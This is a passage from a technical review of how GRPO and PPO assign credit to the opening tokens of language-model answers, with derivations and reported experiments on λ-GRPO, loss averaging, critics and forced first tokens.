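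For a group of eight, the table shows λ-GRPO's average push towards the better of two openers, as a multiple of the gap between their success rates. The calculation leaves out division by the standard deviation and assumes that "To" is the better opener.

| Probability of "To" | GRPO | λ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 0.069 | 0.067 |

λ-GRPO mainly slows the choice down while both openers are common. When "Let" has become rare, it seldom begins more than one rollout in a group, so its term has a count of one and dividing changes nothing. The figures are the same in the other direction if "Let" is better, which means that λ-GRPO does little to bring back an opener that has nearly disappeared. Nor does it favour variety as such. Two equally good openers get an average push of zero under either algorithm.

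Training a model to keep several good options requires changing the objective. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) do this for final outcomes by dividing each outcome's reward by how often that outcome appears in the group, then running GRPO as usual. In an idealised version, the policy has a stationary point where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, so equally good outcomes are equally likely there. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO put most of its probability on one region, while their version covered all four.

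Sinha and colleagues describe the multiplication by probability as the source of a "pathology", but they attribute it to the expected-reward objective, not to an error in how GRPO estimates the gradient. Their method also groups rollouts by final outcome, so two rollouts with different openings and the same outcome count as duplicates.

In *LEAF*, a method for training speech models, Gerogiannis, Yegorova and colleagues (2026) take a middle course by dividing a shared prefix's credit by the square root of the number of rollouts that share it. An opening shared by five rollouts then counts about 2.2 times, compared with five times in GRPO and once in λ-GRPO. They also prove that choosing steps only by how many rollouts share them favours the start of the answer, because sharing can only fall as answers get longer. A method that chooses steps this way can therefore end up training on boilerplate.

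### How much this matters in training

The hidden step rewards matter only if rollouts overlap. Sullivan and Koller trained two copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on mathematics problems. With groups of six rollouts, all but 12 of 6,700 groups had a prefix that some but not all of the rollouts shared. With groups of 36, all 1,100 groups did. This condition is easy to meet, since two rollouts that begin with the same word are enough if another begins differently. But they also found that the proportion of each rollout shared with others rose sharply as validation accuracy levelled off, so the grouping covers more of the answer later in training.

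To test whether the factor $|\lambda|$ does harm, they built a small task for GPT-2-small, an early language model. The model makes four left-or-right choices, which gives 16 paths. One randomly chosen path, the target, earns +1. Any other path that begins with the same one or two moves as the target earns a penalty, and all remaining paths earn +0.7. Each setting had five training runs of 250 steps with groups of 16. The table shows how often the model took the target path in the last 50 steps.

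| Moves shared with the target | Penalty | GRPO | λ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 1 | −1.0 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| 1 | −1.5 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 0.00 | 0.38 |

λ-GRPO did better in all six settings. In the second row, where the gap is largest, the models trained with GRPO did find the best path early on but then stopped taking it.

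The second row isolates the timing problem. Wrong continuations after the target's first move earn −1, while the other first move always earns 0.7. The target's first move is therefore the better choice only when the model follows it with the right three moves more than 85 percent of the time. Until then, GRPO correctly lowers the probability of that first move. λ-GRPO probably helps because it weakens updates to the early moves, which many rollouts share, more than updates to the later moves. The model then has more time to learn the rest of the path before it stops choosing the target's first move.

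Sullivan and Koller designed the task to produce this effect, so it shows only that the effect is possible. An opening that commits the model to an ambitious method might resemble the task's first move, which ruins seven of the eight paths after it, but a neutral opener like "To" probably doesn't. The results are also noisy. Several of the GRPO averages are almost exactly 0, 0.2 or 0.4, as we would expect if each of the five runs either settled on the best path or never took it. An average of 0.40 would then mean that two runs succeeded. At a learning rate five times higher, neither algorithm settled on the best path in any setting.

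Sullivan and Koller then compared the algorithms on real mathematics problems. They trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 1,000 steps with groups of six, both with and without a penalty for drifting from the starting model. These are the average accuracies on five benchmarks, in percent:

| Model | Drift penalty | Before training | GRPO | λ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
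| Qwen | none | 51.8 | 48.4 | 55.8 |
| Qwen | 0.04 | 51.8 | 53.9 | 57.4 |
| Llama | none | 8.1 | 8.4 | 10.0 |
| Llama | 0.04 | 8.1 | 10.0 | 9.7 |

λ-GRPO did better in 15 of 20 comparisons on individual benchmarks, worse in 4 and tied in 1. It also had a higher peak accuracy on validation problems in all four pairs of runs, and on average took less than half as many steps to reach its peak.

Winning 15 of 20 comparisons is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the comparisons come from only four pairs of training runs and are far from independent. Some of the benchmarks are also tiny. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, and one of λ-GRPO's wins there is by a single problem. The reported error margins correspond to one standard error over the test questions and do not include variation between training runs. Only two of the 20 differences are larger than two of these standard errors. Both are for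 Qwen without the drift penalty, where ordinary GRPO left the model worse than it started, so λ-GRPO may have helped mostly by avoiding an unstable run.

The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the first token. λ-GRPO reduces the updates on every shared token, from the opening word to a line of algebra that appears in two rollouts, and it reduces the drift penalty on those tokens by the same factor. A gain could come from any of these changes, or from smaller steps on the parts of an answer that many rollouts repeat.

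## Which training settings push extra credit onto openings?

The most direct cause is a common way of averaging the loss that divides each answer's update by its length. Wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, so their penalties count for less at the opening than the rewards for right answers. Training only on right answers, or splitting a prompt's answers between updates, also upsets the balance of rewards and penalties that normally leaves a shared opening with no credit. Discounting the reward reduces the credit an opening gets, and a learned critic can give it too much or too little.

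### Dividing by the length of the answer

GRPO as first published averages the loss over the tokens of each rollout, then averages over rollouts. A token in a 400-token rollout therefore counts a quarter as much as one in a 100-token rollout. Suppose all four rollouts for a prompt begin with "To". Two are correct and 100 tokens long, with an advantage of +1, and two are wrong and 400 tokens long, with an advantage of −1. The summed weight on "To" is

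$$\frac{2}{100} - \frac{2}{400} = +0.015$$

Every rollout began with "To", so the rewards contain no evidence for or against that opening. "To" still gets three quarters of the upward push that the two correct answers alone would have given it.

This is a derivation from the formula, and it generalises. If $k$ of $G$ rollouts are correct, with length $T_+$, and the rest are wrong, with length $T_-$, the weight on an opening they all share is

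$$\sqrt{k(G-k)}\left(\frac{1}{T_+} - \frac{1}{T_-}\right)$$

The weight is positive when wrong answers are longer than correct ones and negative when they are shorter. It equals $1 - T_+/T_-$ as a fraction of the push from the correct answers alone, where $T_+$ and $T_-$ are the lengths of correct and wrong answers.

Several measurements suggest that wrong answers are usually longer. On 100 problems from GSM8K, *R²PO* (2026) reports averages of 212 tokens for correct answers and 295 for wrong ones after 100 steps of GRPO. If every correct answer had 212 tokens and every wrong one had 295, 28 percent of the push from correct answers would remain on a shared opening. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also reports longer wrong answers for Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained with GRPO. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found the same in *Balanced Aggregation*, with a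 larger gap for Qwen3-1.7B than for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

GRPO's length bias gives each token in a 100-token answer four times the weight of a token in a 400-token answer. The two answers still have equal total weight, because the longer one has four times as many tokens. But each answer has only one first token, so the shorter answer gets four times the weight at that position. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias matters little within a single GRPO step because right and wrong answers contribute about equally to the gradient, which is true of whole answers but not of their first tokens.

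Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, pointed out that this division gives a long wrong answer a smaller penalty per token, so the policy learns to make its wrong answers longer. If so, the extra credit for shared openings should grow during training as the gap in length between right and wrong answers widens. They also found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, so the problem isn't confined to GRPO.

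Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead of the answer's length and also drops the division by the standard deviation. In the original experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B, it made wrong answers substantially shorter than GRPO did. It isn't clear how much of that came from removing the length division. On the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) traced an early rise in response length to the standard deviation's effect on the penalties for wrong answers. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), Dr. GRPO reduces bias but makes gradients noisier.

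Another remedy is to pool all the tokens in a group and average the loss over them once. *DAPO* (2025) adopted pooling for a different reason, so that the model would learn more from good long answers and bad patterns in long answers would be properly penalized. Pooling also gives every first token in the group the same weight, so their advantages cancel.

Pooling has a bias of its own. If wrong answers are longer, they supply more tokens and dominate the update as a whole. Huang and colleagues therefore average right and wrong answers separately, then weight the two averages by the number of answers in each. For the four rollouts above, this brings the extra credit back:

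| Averaging rule | Weight on "To" in each correct rollout | Weight on "To" in each wrong rollout | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within each rollout (original GRPO) | 1/100 | 1/400 | +0.015 |
| Over all tokens in the group | 4/1,000 | 4/1,000 | 0 |
| Division by a constant of 1,000 | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 | 0 |
| Separately for right and wrong answers | 1/100 | 1/400 | +0.015 |

(The weights leave out a factor of one quarter, for the group size, that all four rules have in common.)

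The weights on "To", the most common opener, can have a positive sum without making "To" more likely on average. If "To" and "Let" succeed equally often and lead to answers of the same lengths, both have the same positive average weight, and the softmax cancels it, as in the earlier case of training without a baseline. Dividing by length then acts like a baseline that is too low, so it adds to the random drift described earlier.

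The bias becomes systematic when openers lead to answers of different lengths. Let both openers succeed half the time and give 400-token answers when they fail, but let correct answers have 100 tokens after "To" and 200 after "Let". The average weight per rollout, with advantages of +1 and −1, is

$$\text{"To"}: \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{100} - \tfrac{1}{400}\right) = 0.00375 \qquad \text{"Let"}: \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{200} - \tfrac{1}{400}\right) = 0.00125$$

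"To" now gains probability on average, although it is no more likely to lead to a correct answer. In the same way, training could favour an opener that leads into a shortcut over one that leads into careful casework. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a similar effect in an object-detection model. Short rollouts were more likely to have a positive advantage early in training, so dividing by length pushed the model towards reporting fewer objects.

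Does removing the extra credit improve training? Huang and colleagues compared three of the rules on two models and two datasets, with groups of 16 and 500 training steps. These are the average accuracies at the last step over six benchmarks, in percent:

| Model and training data | Within each rollout | Pooled tokens | Right and wrong separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5 | 33.6 | 34.2 |
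| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8 | 43.6 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7 | 32.9 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1 | 43.5 | 46.4 |

Pooling, the only one of the three rules that gives a shared opening no extra credit, finished last in three of the four settings. This suggests that other effects of the averaging rule matter more for accuracy than extra credit for openings does. It doesn't show that the extra credit is harmless, because the rules change the weight of every token in an answer.

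### Training on right answers only

If we discard the failures after computing the advantages, the pushes on a shared opening no longer cancel. With six successes out of eight, they add up to 6 × 0.577 = +3.46. Like length division, this adds to the random drift but does not favour either of two equally good openers on average.

Cheng and colleagues propose that wrong answers do more than balance the credit of prefixes they share exactly with right answers. Their argument starts from an observation they call token flipping. When they recorded the log-probability of every token in a batch before and after a single GRPO step, nearly half the tokens had moved against the sign of their rollout's advantage, becoming less likely in right answers or more likely in wrong ones. The proportions of tokens that rose and fell were very similar in right and wrong answers. The flipping largely disappeared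 when they trained on right answers alone.

The explanation is that tokens share the model's parameters, so an update for one token also moves others. To first order, the log-probability of token $j$ changes by

$$\Delta \log p_j \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\Big(A_j \lVert g_j \rVert^2 + \sum_{k \neq j} A_k \langle g_j, g_k \rangle\Big)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $N$ is the number of tokens, and $g_j$ is the gradient of token $j$'s log-probability. The first term in the brackets comes from the token's own advantage. The second is the coupling term, which adds up the influence of all the other tokens. If two gradients point in similar directions, a push on one token also moves the other the same way.

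To see which pairs are strongly coupled, Cheng and colleagues looked only at the model's last layer. There, $\langle g_j, g_k \rangle$ is the similarity of the model's internal states at the two positions times a factor that depends on the predicted probabilities. For two occurrences of the same token $o$, that factor is roughly

$$(1-\pi_j(o))(1-\pi_k(o))$$

The factor is 0.25 if the model gave the token a probability of 0.5 both times, and 0.0001 if it gave 0.99 both times. For two different tokens, the factor is usually near zero because the model seldom gives either one much probability where the other appeared. Coupling therefore occurs mostly between identical tokens that the model was unsure about.

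Their cancellation hypothesis follows from this. If a token appears in both right and wrong answers, its coupled pushes tend to cancel, even when the surrounding text differs. Tokens that appear mainly in right answers keep more of their credit.

Cheng and colleagues found support for the coupling part of the argument by removing selected tokens from the loss and checking how a given token's update changed. Low-confidence tokens identical to the given token had been raising its probability in about 75 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for random tokens. However, the last-layer approximation is rough, and it predicted the direction of the full update for only about 70 percent of tokens.

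In *Token Hidden Reward*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured a related quantity, each token's effect on the probability of the correct answers in its group. Most tokens had almost no effect, and both right and wrong answers contained some tokens that raised this probability and some that lowered it. Training only on the few tokens with large effects gave about the same accuracy as training on all tokens.

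At the first token, different words can also be strongly coupled, because raising the probability of one takes probability from the others. If "To" has probability 0.9 and "Let" has 0.1, the exact factor is +0.02 when two rollouts both begin with "To" and −0.18 when one begins with "To" and the other with "Let". These effects balance on average because "To" is nine times as common, as in the earlier calculation for success-only training.

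Cheng and colleagues found that updates on successes alone mostly make template and formatting tokens more likely. They compared these with updates that also included failures, using the same starting checkpoint and the same rollouts, so the difference must come from including the failures. But they also measured the changes on those rollouts. A token that becomes more likely after one batch may become less likely after the next, so the result does not show that template tokens keep becoming more likely over a whole run.

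Cheng and colleagues also didn't isolate openings, because they grouped tokens by part of speech rather than by position. "Let" is a verb, so it would presumably count as a meaningful word, along with the verbs that describe reasoning steps, even when it is only a habitual way to begin.

Their measurements of token value, also described in the previous section, have the same limitation. The difference in value between the tokens that GRPO raised and those it lowered was only thousandths of a point of success probability. It grew with larger batches and more rollouts per prompt, but shrank and sometimes reversed when nearly all the rewards in a batch were the same. We would expect this if the useful credit came from comparing right answers with wrong ones.

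*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) trained models on only right answers or only wrong ones, and found the same trends in performance when it repeated the runs without length division. The repeat tested whether length division explains some of the differences between the two kinds of training, since it favours short answers when training on right ones and long answers when training on wrong ones.

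### Splitting a prompt's answers between updates

Training code usually divides a batch of rollouts into mini-batches and updates the model after each one. If it assigns rollouts at random, rollouts for the same prompt can end up in different mini-batches.

If the same group of eight rollouts, all beginning with "To", is split at random into two mini-batches of four, there is a 43 percent chance that one mini-batch gets four successes and the other gets two successes and two failures. The pushes on "To" are then +2.31 and −2.31. They would cancel in a single update, but here the first update changes the model before the second push is applied, so they cancel only approximately. The mini-batch with the failures is equally likely to come first, so splitting adds noise to the opening's credit without consistently pushing it upwards.

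In the most extreme version, Cheng and colleagues put right and wrong answers into separate mini-batches, and performance fell substantially. They then tested two changes to ordinary training. Query-preserved mini-batching keeps all the answers to a prompt in the same update. Reward-balanced batching collects rollouts until right and wrong answers are both well represented. The table gives average percentage accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

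| Model | Ordinary GRPO | Query-preserved | Reward-balanced | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.9 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.8 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained the most, 7.2 points, partly because ordinary training collapsed on that model. The other two models gained 4.2 and 1.7 points. All these runs averaged the loss over pooled tokens, so dividing by answer length does not affect the comparison.

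The gains may partly come from better credit for openings, but only query-preserved mini-batching addresses that credit directly. A prompt's advantages already sum to zero whatever its mix of right and wrong answers, so balancing rewards across a batch can affect a shared opening mainly through the opening's coupling with other prompts. Cheng and colleagues did not report how the distribution of openings changed under either method.

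### Discounting and learned critics

A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. In a 1,000-token answer, the first token comes 999 steps before the last, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ it gets only $0.99^{999}$, or about 0.00004, of the final reward, while the last token gets all of it. Openings therefore get almost no credit, whether they are right or wrong.

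Discounting also favours openers that lead to short answers. The first token's share would be about 0.0066 in a 500-token answer, roughly 150 times its share in a 1,000-token answer. This seldom arises because language-model training normally uses $\gamma = 1$, as *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) notes.

A similar decay does occur in PPO, which turns the estimates of its second network, known as the critic, into advantages with a method called generalized advantage estimation:

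$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V_{t+1} - \hat V_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$, which is zero until the last token, and $\hat V_t$ is the critic's estimate just before token $t$. The difference $\delta_t$ is therefore the change in the estimated chance of success when the model adds that token. The parameter $\lambda$ controls how much the changes after later tokens count. For the first token of a $T$-token answer with $\gamma = 1$ and final reward $R$, the sum becomes

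$$A_1 = (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-1}\lambda^{l-1}\hat V_{1+l} + \lambda^{T-1}R - \hat V_1$$

The first token's credit is a weighted average of the critic's later estimates and the actual reward, minus the critic's estimate for the prompt alone. With the common setting $\lambda = 0.95$ and a 1,000-token answer, the reward's weight in that average is about $6 \times 10^{-23}$. Almost two thirds of the weight falls on the estimates the critic makes after each of the first 20 tokens.

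With a perfect critic, this would help. In the earlier example, where "To" succeeds 88 percent of the time and the average is 87.8 percent, $\lambda = 0$ would give "To" exactly +0.002, with no noise from later tokens. But if the critic's estimates barely respond to the opener, the opener gets almost no credit even when it affects the outcome. Setting $\lambda = 1$ removes the dependence on how those estimates respond to the opener. The first token then gets $R - \hat V_1$, which is GRPO's credit with a learned baseline in place of the group mean, and again includes all the noise from the rest of the answer.

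A poor critic can also give openings too much credit. Yuan and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics and found that the earlier a token came, the more its advantage was biased upwards. They had started the critic from a reward model, as is common. A reward model is trained to score finished answers, so it gives low scores to unfinished ones. The critic's estimates therefore rose as an answer got longer, even if its chance of success did not. Each rise counted as a positive $\delta$, and the earliest tokens accumulated the most of them.

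This directly measures over-crediting by position. As a result of the over-crediting, the model's answers became much shorter, and its accuracy on AIME problems was only 5.6 percent. Yuan and colleagues corrected the critic's starting point by first training it on answers from a frozen policy, and the length collapse did not recur. They also used separate values of $\lambda$, keeping 1 for training the critic and using a lower value for the policy's advantages. *VAPO* (2025) later adopted both changes.

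With the critic's setting fixed at 1, the policy's $\lambda$ had a large effect on AIME accuracy:

| $\lambda$ for the policy | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1.00 | 29.4% |

Only the last setting passes the full reward back to the opening, and it did worst. Removing that noisy credit from early tokens may have helped, but $\lambda$ changes the credit of nearly every token, so the gain can't be attributed to the change at the opening.

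Critics are also poor at identifying which steps matter. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a PPO critic's estimates with success rates from 128 sampled continuations at each of nine checkpoints in an answer. The critic got the direction of change right 50.3 percent of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9 percent at the last, no better than guessing. In one answer, a false claim that an equation had only one solution cut the chance of success by 99 percentage points, while the critic's estimate rose by nearly 4. The comparison doesn't cover first tokens, because the checkpoints began a tenth of the way into each answer. But a critic that misses changes this large is unlikely to detect a difference of 0.2 points between openers.

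Wang and colleagues' alternative critic learns how much each token changes the log-odds of success and adds up the changes. By Bayes' rule, the true change for a first token is the logarithm of the share of right answers that begin with it divided by the share of wrong answers that do. In the same example, "To" begins 90.2 percent of right answers and 88.5 percent of wrong ones, so the change is about +0.019, which raises the chance of success from 87.8 to 88.0 percent.

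At the last four checkpoints, the new critic was right about the direction of change 4 to 7 percentage points more often than the standard one. Average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.5 to 45.9 percent for Qwen3-8B-Base, compared with 38.5 percent for GRPO. With $\lambda = 1$, however, the first token's credit is still the final reward minus the critic's estimate for the prompt. The new critic can only improve that estimate and cannot remove the effect of randomly sampled later tokens from the credit.

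## Does the choice of opening change whether the answer is right?

On mathematics problems, forcing an instruction-tuned model to begin with a word it would almost never choose lowers its accuracy by zero to six percentage points. The effect is larger in one base model, and in reasoning models whose first word affects how long they reason. The first several hundred tokens, in which a model commits to a method, matter much more than the first word.

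### Forcing the first token

Kim and No measured the effect of the first token by choosing it themselves. For each problem, they ranked the possible first tokens by the model's probabilities, forced the answer to begin with the token at a given rank, and let the model generate the rest as usual. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, the top token has an average probability of 0.653, and answers that begin with it are correct 87.69 percent of the time. The twentieth token has an average probability of 0.000013, about 50,000 times lower, but accuracy drops only 2.3 points, to 85.41 percent.

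They repeated the test on models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. BigMath is a large collection of problems, most of them harder than those in GSM8K.

| Model | Problems | Probability of top token | Correct after top token | Correct after twentieth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | GSM8K | 0.570 | 75.3% | 70.4% |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | GSM8K | 0.739 | 70.8% | 68.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | 0.653 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
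| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | BigMath, easier part | 0.711 | 43.1% | 37.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | BigMath, easier part | 0.753 | 28.0% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | BigMath | 0.606 | 31.0% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | GSM8K | 0.773 | 92.5% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | GSM8K | 0.974 | 96.4% | 90.1% |
| Gemma4-31B, instruction-tuned | GSM8K | 0.995 | 96.66% | 96.63% |

In all nine cases, answers were less accurate after the model's twentieth-ranked opening token than after its first, though the difference was negligible for Gemma, so the models' preferences are not arbitrary. The gaps can be larger in relative terms than they look. Qwen3.6-27B made nearly three times as many errors after its twentieth-ranked token as after its first, and Qwen2.5-7B lost almost a fifth of its correct answers on BigMath.

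We can use these figures to roughly estimate how much credit a common opener should get. If every other opener had the same success rate as the twentieth, Qwen2.5-7B's average success rate on GSM8K would be 0.653 × 87.69 + 0.347 × 85.41 = 86.9 percent. The top opener should then get a credit of 0.008, which is its own success rate minus the average. In a single correct rollout, it gets 1 − 0.869 = 0.131 before division by the standard deviation. That is about 17 times too much, though failures that begin with the same word cancel most of the excess on average.

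However, the accuracy of the base version of Gemma4-31B, which has had no instruction tuning, falls from 70.0 percent after the most likely first token to 55.3 percent after the twentieth most likely. Its first-token probabilities are also much less concentrated. Accuracy may fall because an unusual first word leads a base model into some other kind of text, whereas an instruction-tuned model answers the question anyway. RLVR sometimes starts from base models, and early in such a run the usual openers could become more probable because they do lead to more correct answers.

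All of these success rates are averages over many problems. If "Let" raised the success rate by ten points on half the problems and lowered it by ten on the other half, the average would not change, even though the opener mattered on every problem. Kim and No give an example in which the opener might have mattered. Eight ordinary attempts at a problem about glasses of water, nearly all beginning with "To" or "First", were all wrong, while eight attempts spread evenly over "Let", "First", "Given" and "Initially" were all right. But they picked this example to illustrate their sampling method, and the opener can't be the whole explanation because "First" appears in both sets.

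### Different openers lead to different answers

Changing the first word can change the text that follows, even when accuracy stays similar. Kim and No removed the first token from each rollout, converted the remaining text into a vector representing its meaning, and measured the average distance between vectors for the same problem. Rollouts were more varied than ordinary ones when their first tokens were drawn evenly from the top twenty, and even when they all began with the twentieth-ranked token.

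The measure is affected by wording as well as method, so part of the difference may be phrasing. Separately, during training, groups with more varied openers also produced a larger number of distinct final answers, though that count includes wrong ones. Kim and No say their accuracy result shows "viability, not equivalence," meaning that the model can usually still solve the problem after an unusual opener but may solve it differently.

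### When the first word sets the length

The strongest evidence that first words are not harmless comes from reasoning models. *Beyond the Opening* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied three models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Nearly all of their answers begin with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First". "Okay" and "Alright" usually lead to long reasoning with repeated checks, while "To" and "First" usually lead to short, direct solutions.

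To find out whether the word itself affects length, they took the first 50 tokens of an existing answer, replaced only the first one, and had the model continue from there. These are the results on the MATH-500 problems:

| Model | Replacement | Remaining tokens, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | "To" or "First" → "Okay" | 354 → 2,806 | 66.5% → 77.6% |
| Qwen-7B | "To" or "First" → "Okay" | 333 → 1,786 | 75.8% → 86.4% |
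| Llama-8B | "To" or "First" → "Okay" | 337 → 2,272 | 58.6% → 78.1% |
| Qwen-1.5B | "Okay" or "Alright" → "To" | 3,503 → 1,368 | 78.0% → 73.5% |
| Qwen-7B | "Okay" or "Alright" → "To" | 2,960 → 2,133 | 88.3% → 88.4% |
| Llama-8B | "Okay" or "Alright" → "To" | 3,253 → 2,236 | 81.7% → 79.3% |

Changing one word to "Okay" raised accuracy by 11 to 20 points, even though the next 49 tokens stayed the same. The opposite change lowered accuracy by at most 4.5 points, probably because well over a thousand tokens of reasoning still followed. On the easier GSM8K problems, where extra checking has fewer errors to correct, replacing "Okay" or "Alright" with "To" cut Qwen-7B's remaining reasoning from 1,139 tokens to 414 but lowered its accuracy only from 95.0 to 94.8 percent.

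The first word of an answer can still affect the model's predictions late in the text. Liu and colleagues compared the model's next-token probabilities under two different first words, keeping the text after the first word identical. A tenth of the positions accounted for 69 to 82 percent of the total difference, and some of them came late in the answer. When they prevented the model from attending to the first token at the most sensitive positions, the difference in length between answers starting with "First" and those starting with "Okay" shrank by 51 to 96 percent on the two mathematics datasets.

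This does not contradict the forced-token results, because the models differ. Kim and No tested ordinary instruction-tuned models and ran Qwen3.6-27B with its thinking mode off. The first word can determine whether a model reasons briefly or at length only if the model has learned to do both and starts each with different words.

In such a model, RLVR should make "Okay" more likely on hard problems. An observer who saw only this rise could mistake correct credit for over-crediting. Dividing the loss by answer length could work against "Okay", the better opener here, because it favours openers whose correct answers are short.

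### From the first word to the first step

A model succeeds about as often when continuing the first few tokens of a wrong answer as when continuing those of a right one, but the success rates diverge as the prefix gets longer. Ji, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The First Few Tokens Are All You Need*, took one correct and one incorrect answer to each of 500 problems, cut them off at various lengths, and sampled 32 continuations from each cut. With four-token prefixes, Qwen-Math-7B-Instruct succeeded 85.7 percent of the time when continuing correct answers and 86.1 percent when continuing incorrect ones. The two rates stayed close for about the first 16 tokens, then moved apart. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct succeeded 54.2 percent of the time from the prompt alone and 96.2 percent from the first 512 tokens of a correct answer, while its success rate from incorrect answers fell steeply.

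This result shows that the openings a model normally uses don't separate its successes from its failures. Many attempts at a problem share their first few tokens, so the comparison at four tokens is often between identical prefixes and gives limited evidence about alternative openings. Testing the effect of an unusual opening requires forcing the model to use it.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Well Begun, Half Done*, used a similar design with much longer prefixes and found large effects. They kept the first 15 percent of each answer and sampled eight continuations. Prefixes from wrong answers lowered accuracy by as much as 27.5 points on the AIME 2024 competition problems. Across their tests, prefixes from right answers raised accuracy by up to 20.2 points. Adding "wait" or "however" after a bad prefix, to prompt the model to reconsider, recovered at most 9.2 points. They call this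 the beginning lock-in effect.

Fifteen percent of a 10,000-token answer is 1,500 tokens, enough to choose a method, set up equations and make a mistake. A longer prefix from a failed answer is more likely to contain the error that made it fail, and Sun and colleagues found that the effect kept growing until the prefix covered about 35 percent of the answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the beginning matters more than the middle.

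Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) also use a long "first step" in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, counting everything before the model first writes "Alternatively". They sampled 64 answers to each of 60 AIME problems, excluded the problems that a model always or never solved, and had the model give an answer based on its first step alone. When that early answer was wrong, the accuracy of the full answer was about 40 points lower on average. The drop was 43 points on the hardest problems and 33 on the easiest.

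That comparison is a correlation, and problem difficulty could explain part of it even within those groups. Liao and colleagues therefore changed the first step directly. They gave each model a correct solution as its first step, with the statement of the final answer removed, and then gave it the same solution with the correct answer changed by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. Accuracy fell from 94.8 to 28.5 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and from 71.4 to 37.0 percent for Qwen3-8B. The change caused the drop, but the altered text is a nearly complete solution containing a wrong result. The experiment therefore tests whether a model will correct a false result placed in its own reasoning, which differs considerably from testing how a good or bad start affects the work that follows.

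A third test is closer to that question. Liao and colleagues collected faulty first steps, averaging 1,355 tokens, for 53 problems, and kept only those from which two models had failed to recover. Most models scored 3.7 to 11.4 points lower when they continued from these steps than when they wrote their own, but the largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, scored no lower. The drops are smaller than 40 points partly because a model's own first steps on such hard problems are often wrong too. Recovery seems to depend on the model, so these figures from 2025 may overstate how much a faulty start lowers the scores of current models.

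A discourse word such as "To" leaves every method available and has little effect on accuracy unless the model has learned to link it to a style of reasoning, but a first step that sets up the wrong equation restricts what can sensibly follow. The opening begins to matter somewhere between the first dozen tokens and the first several hundred. Liao and colleagues found a hint of this when they used a reward model to pick the most promising 16 of 64 partial answers. Selection worked well with 512 tokens of each answer and less well with 256, probably because the shorter text contained too little reasoning to judge.

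### Training only on the beginning

If early tokens matter so much, a model might learn faster from them alone. Sun and colleagues tested this by training on only the first 15 percent of each answer, rising to 35 percent later in training. They reward each prefix by the number of correct answers among the original and eight fresh continuations. Qwen3-4B trained this way averaged 69.3 percent accuracy on five benchmarks, compared with 60.4 percent with GRPO and 64.4 percent with DAPO.

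Most of that gain seems to come from the extra continuations. With one continuation per prefix, the method scored 60.5 percent, about the same as GRPO. It scored 66.1 percent with four, 69.4 with eight and 69.5 with sixteen. More continuations also mean more sampled text per training step, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate their effect on credit accuracy. Still, the results suggest that concentrating on the beginning helps mainly when it is credited accurately.

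*Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for coding agents, which work through a software task in many steps. It compares training on the early steps of each run, scored against written criteria, with training on whole runs. The early-step method solved 3.5 percentage points more of the validation tasks after the same number of updates and used about half as many tokens. Training on early steps worked less well when the reward was the final test result. The paper attributes this partly to noise, because the final result also depends on later actions.

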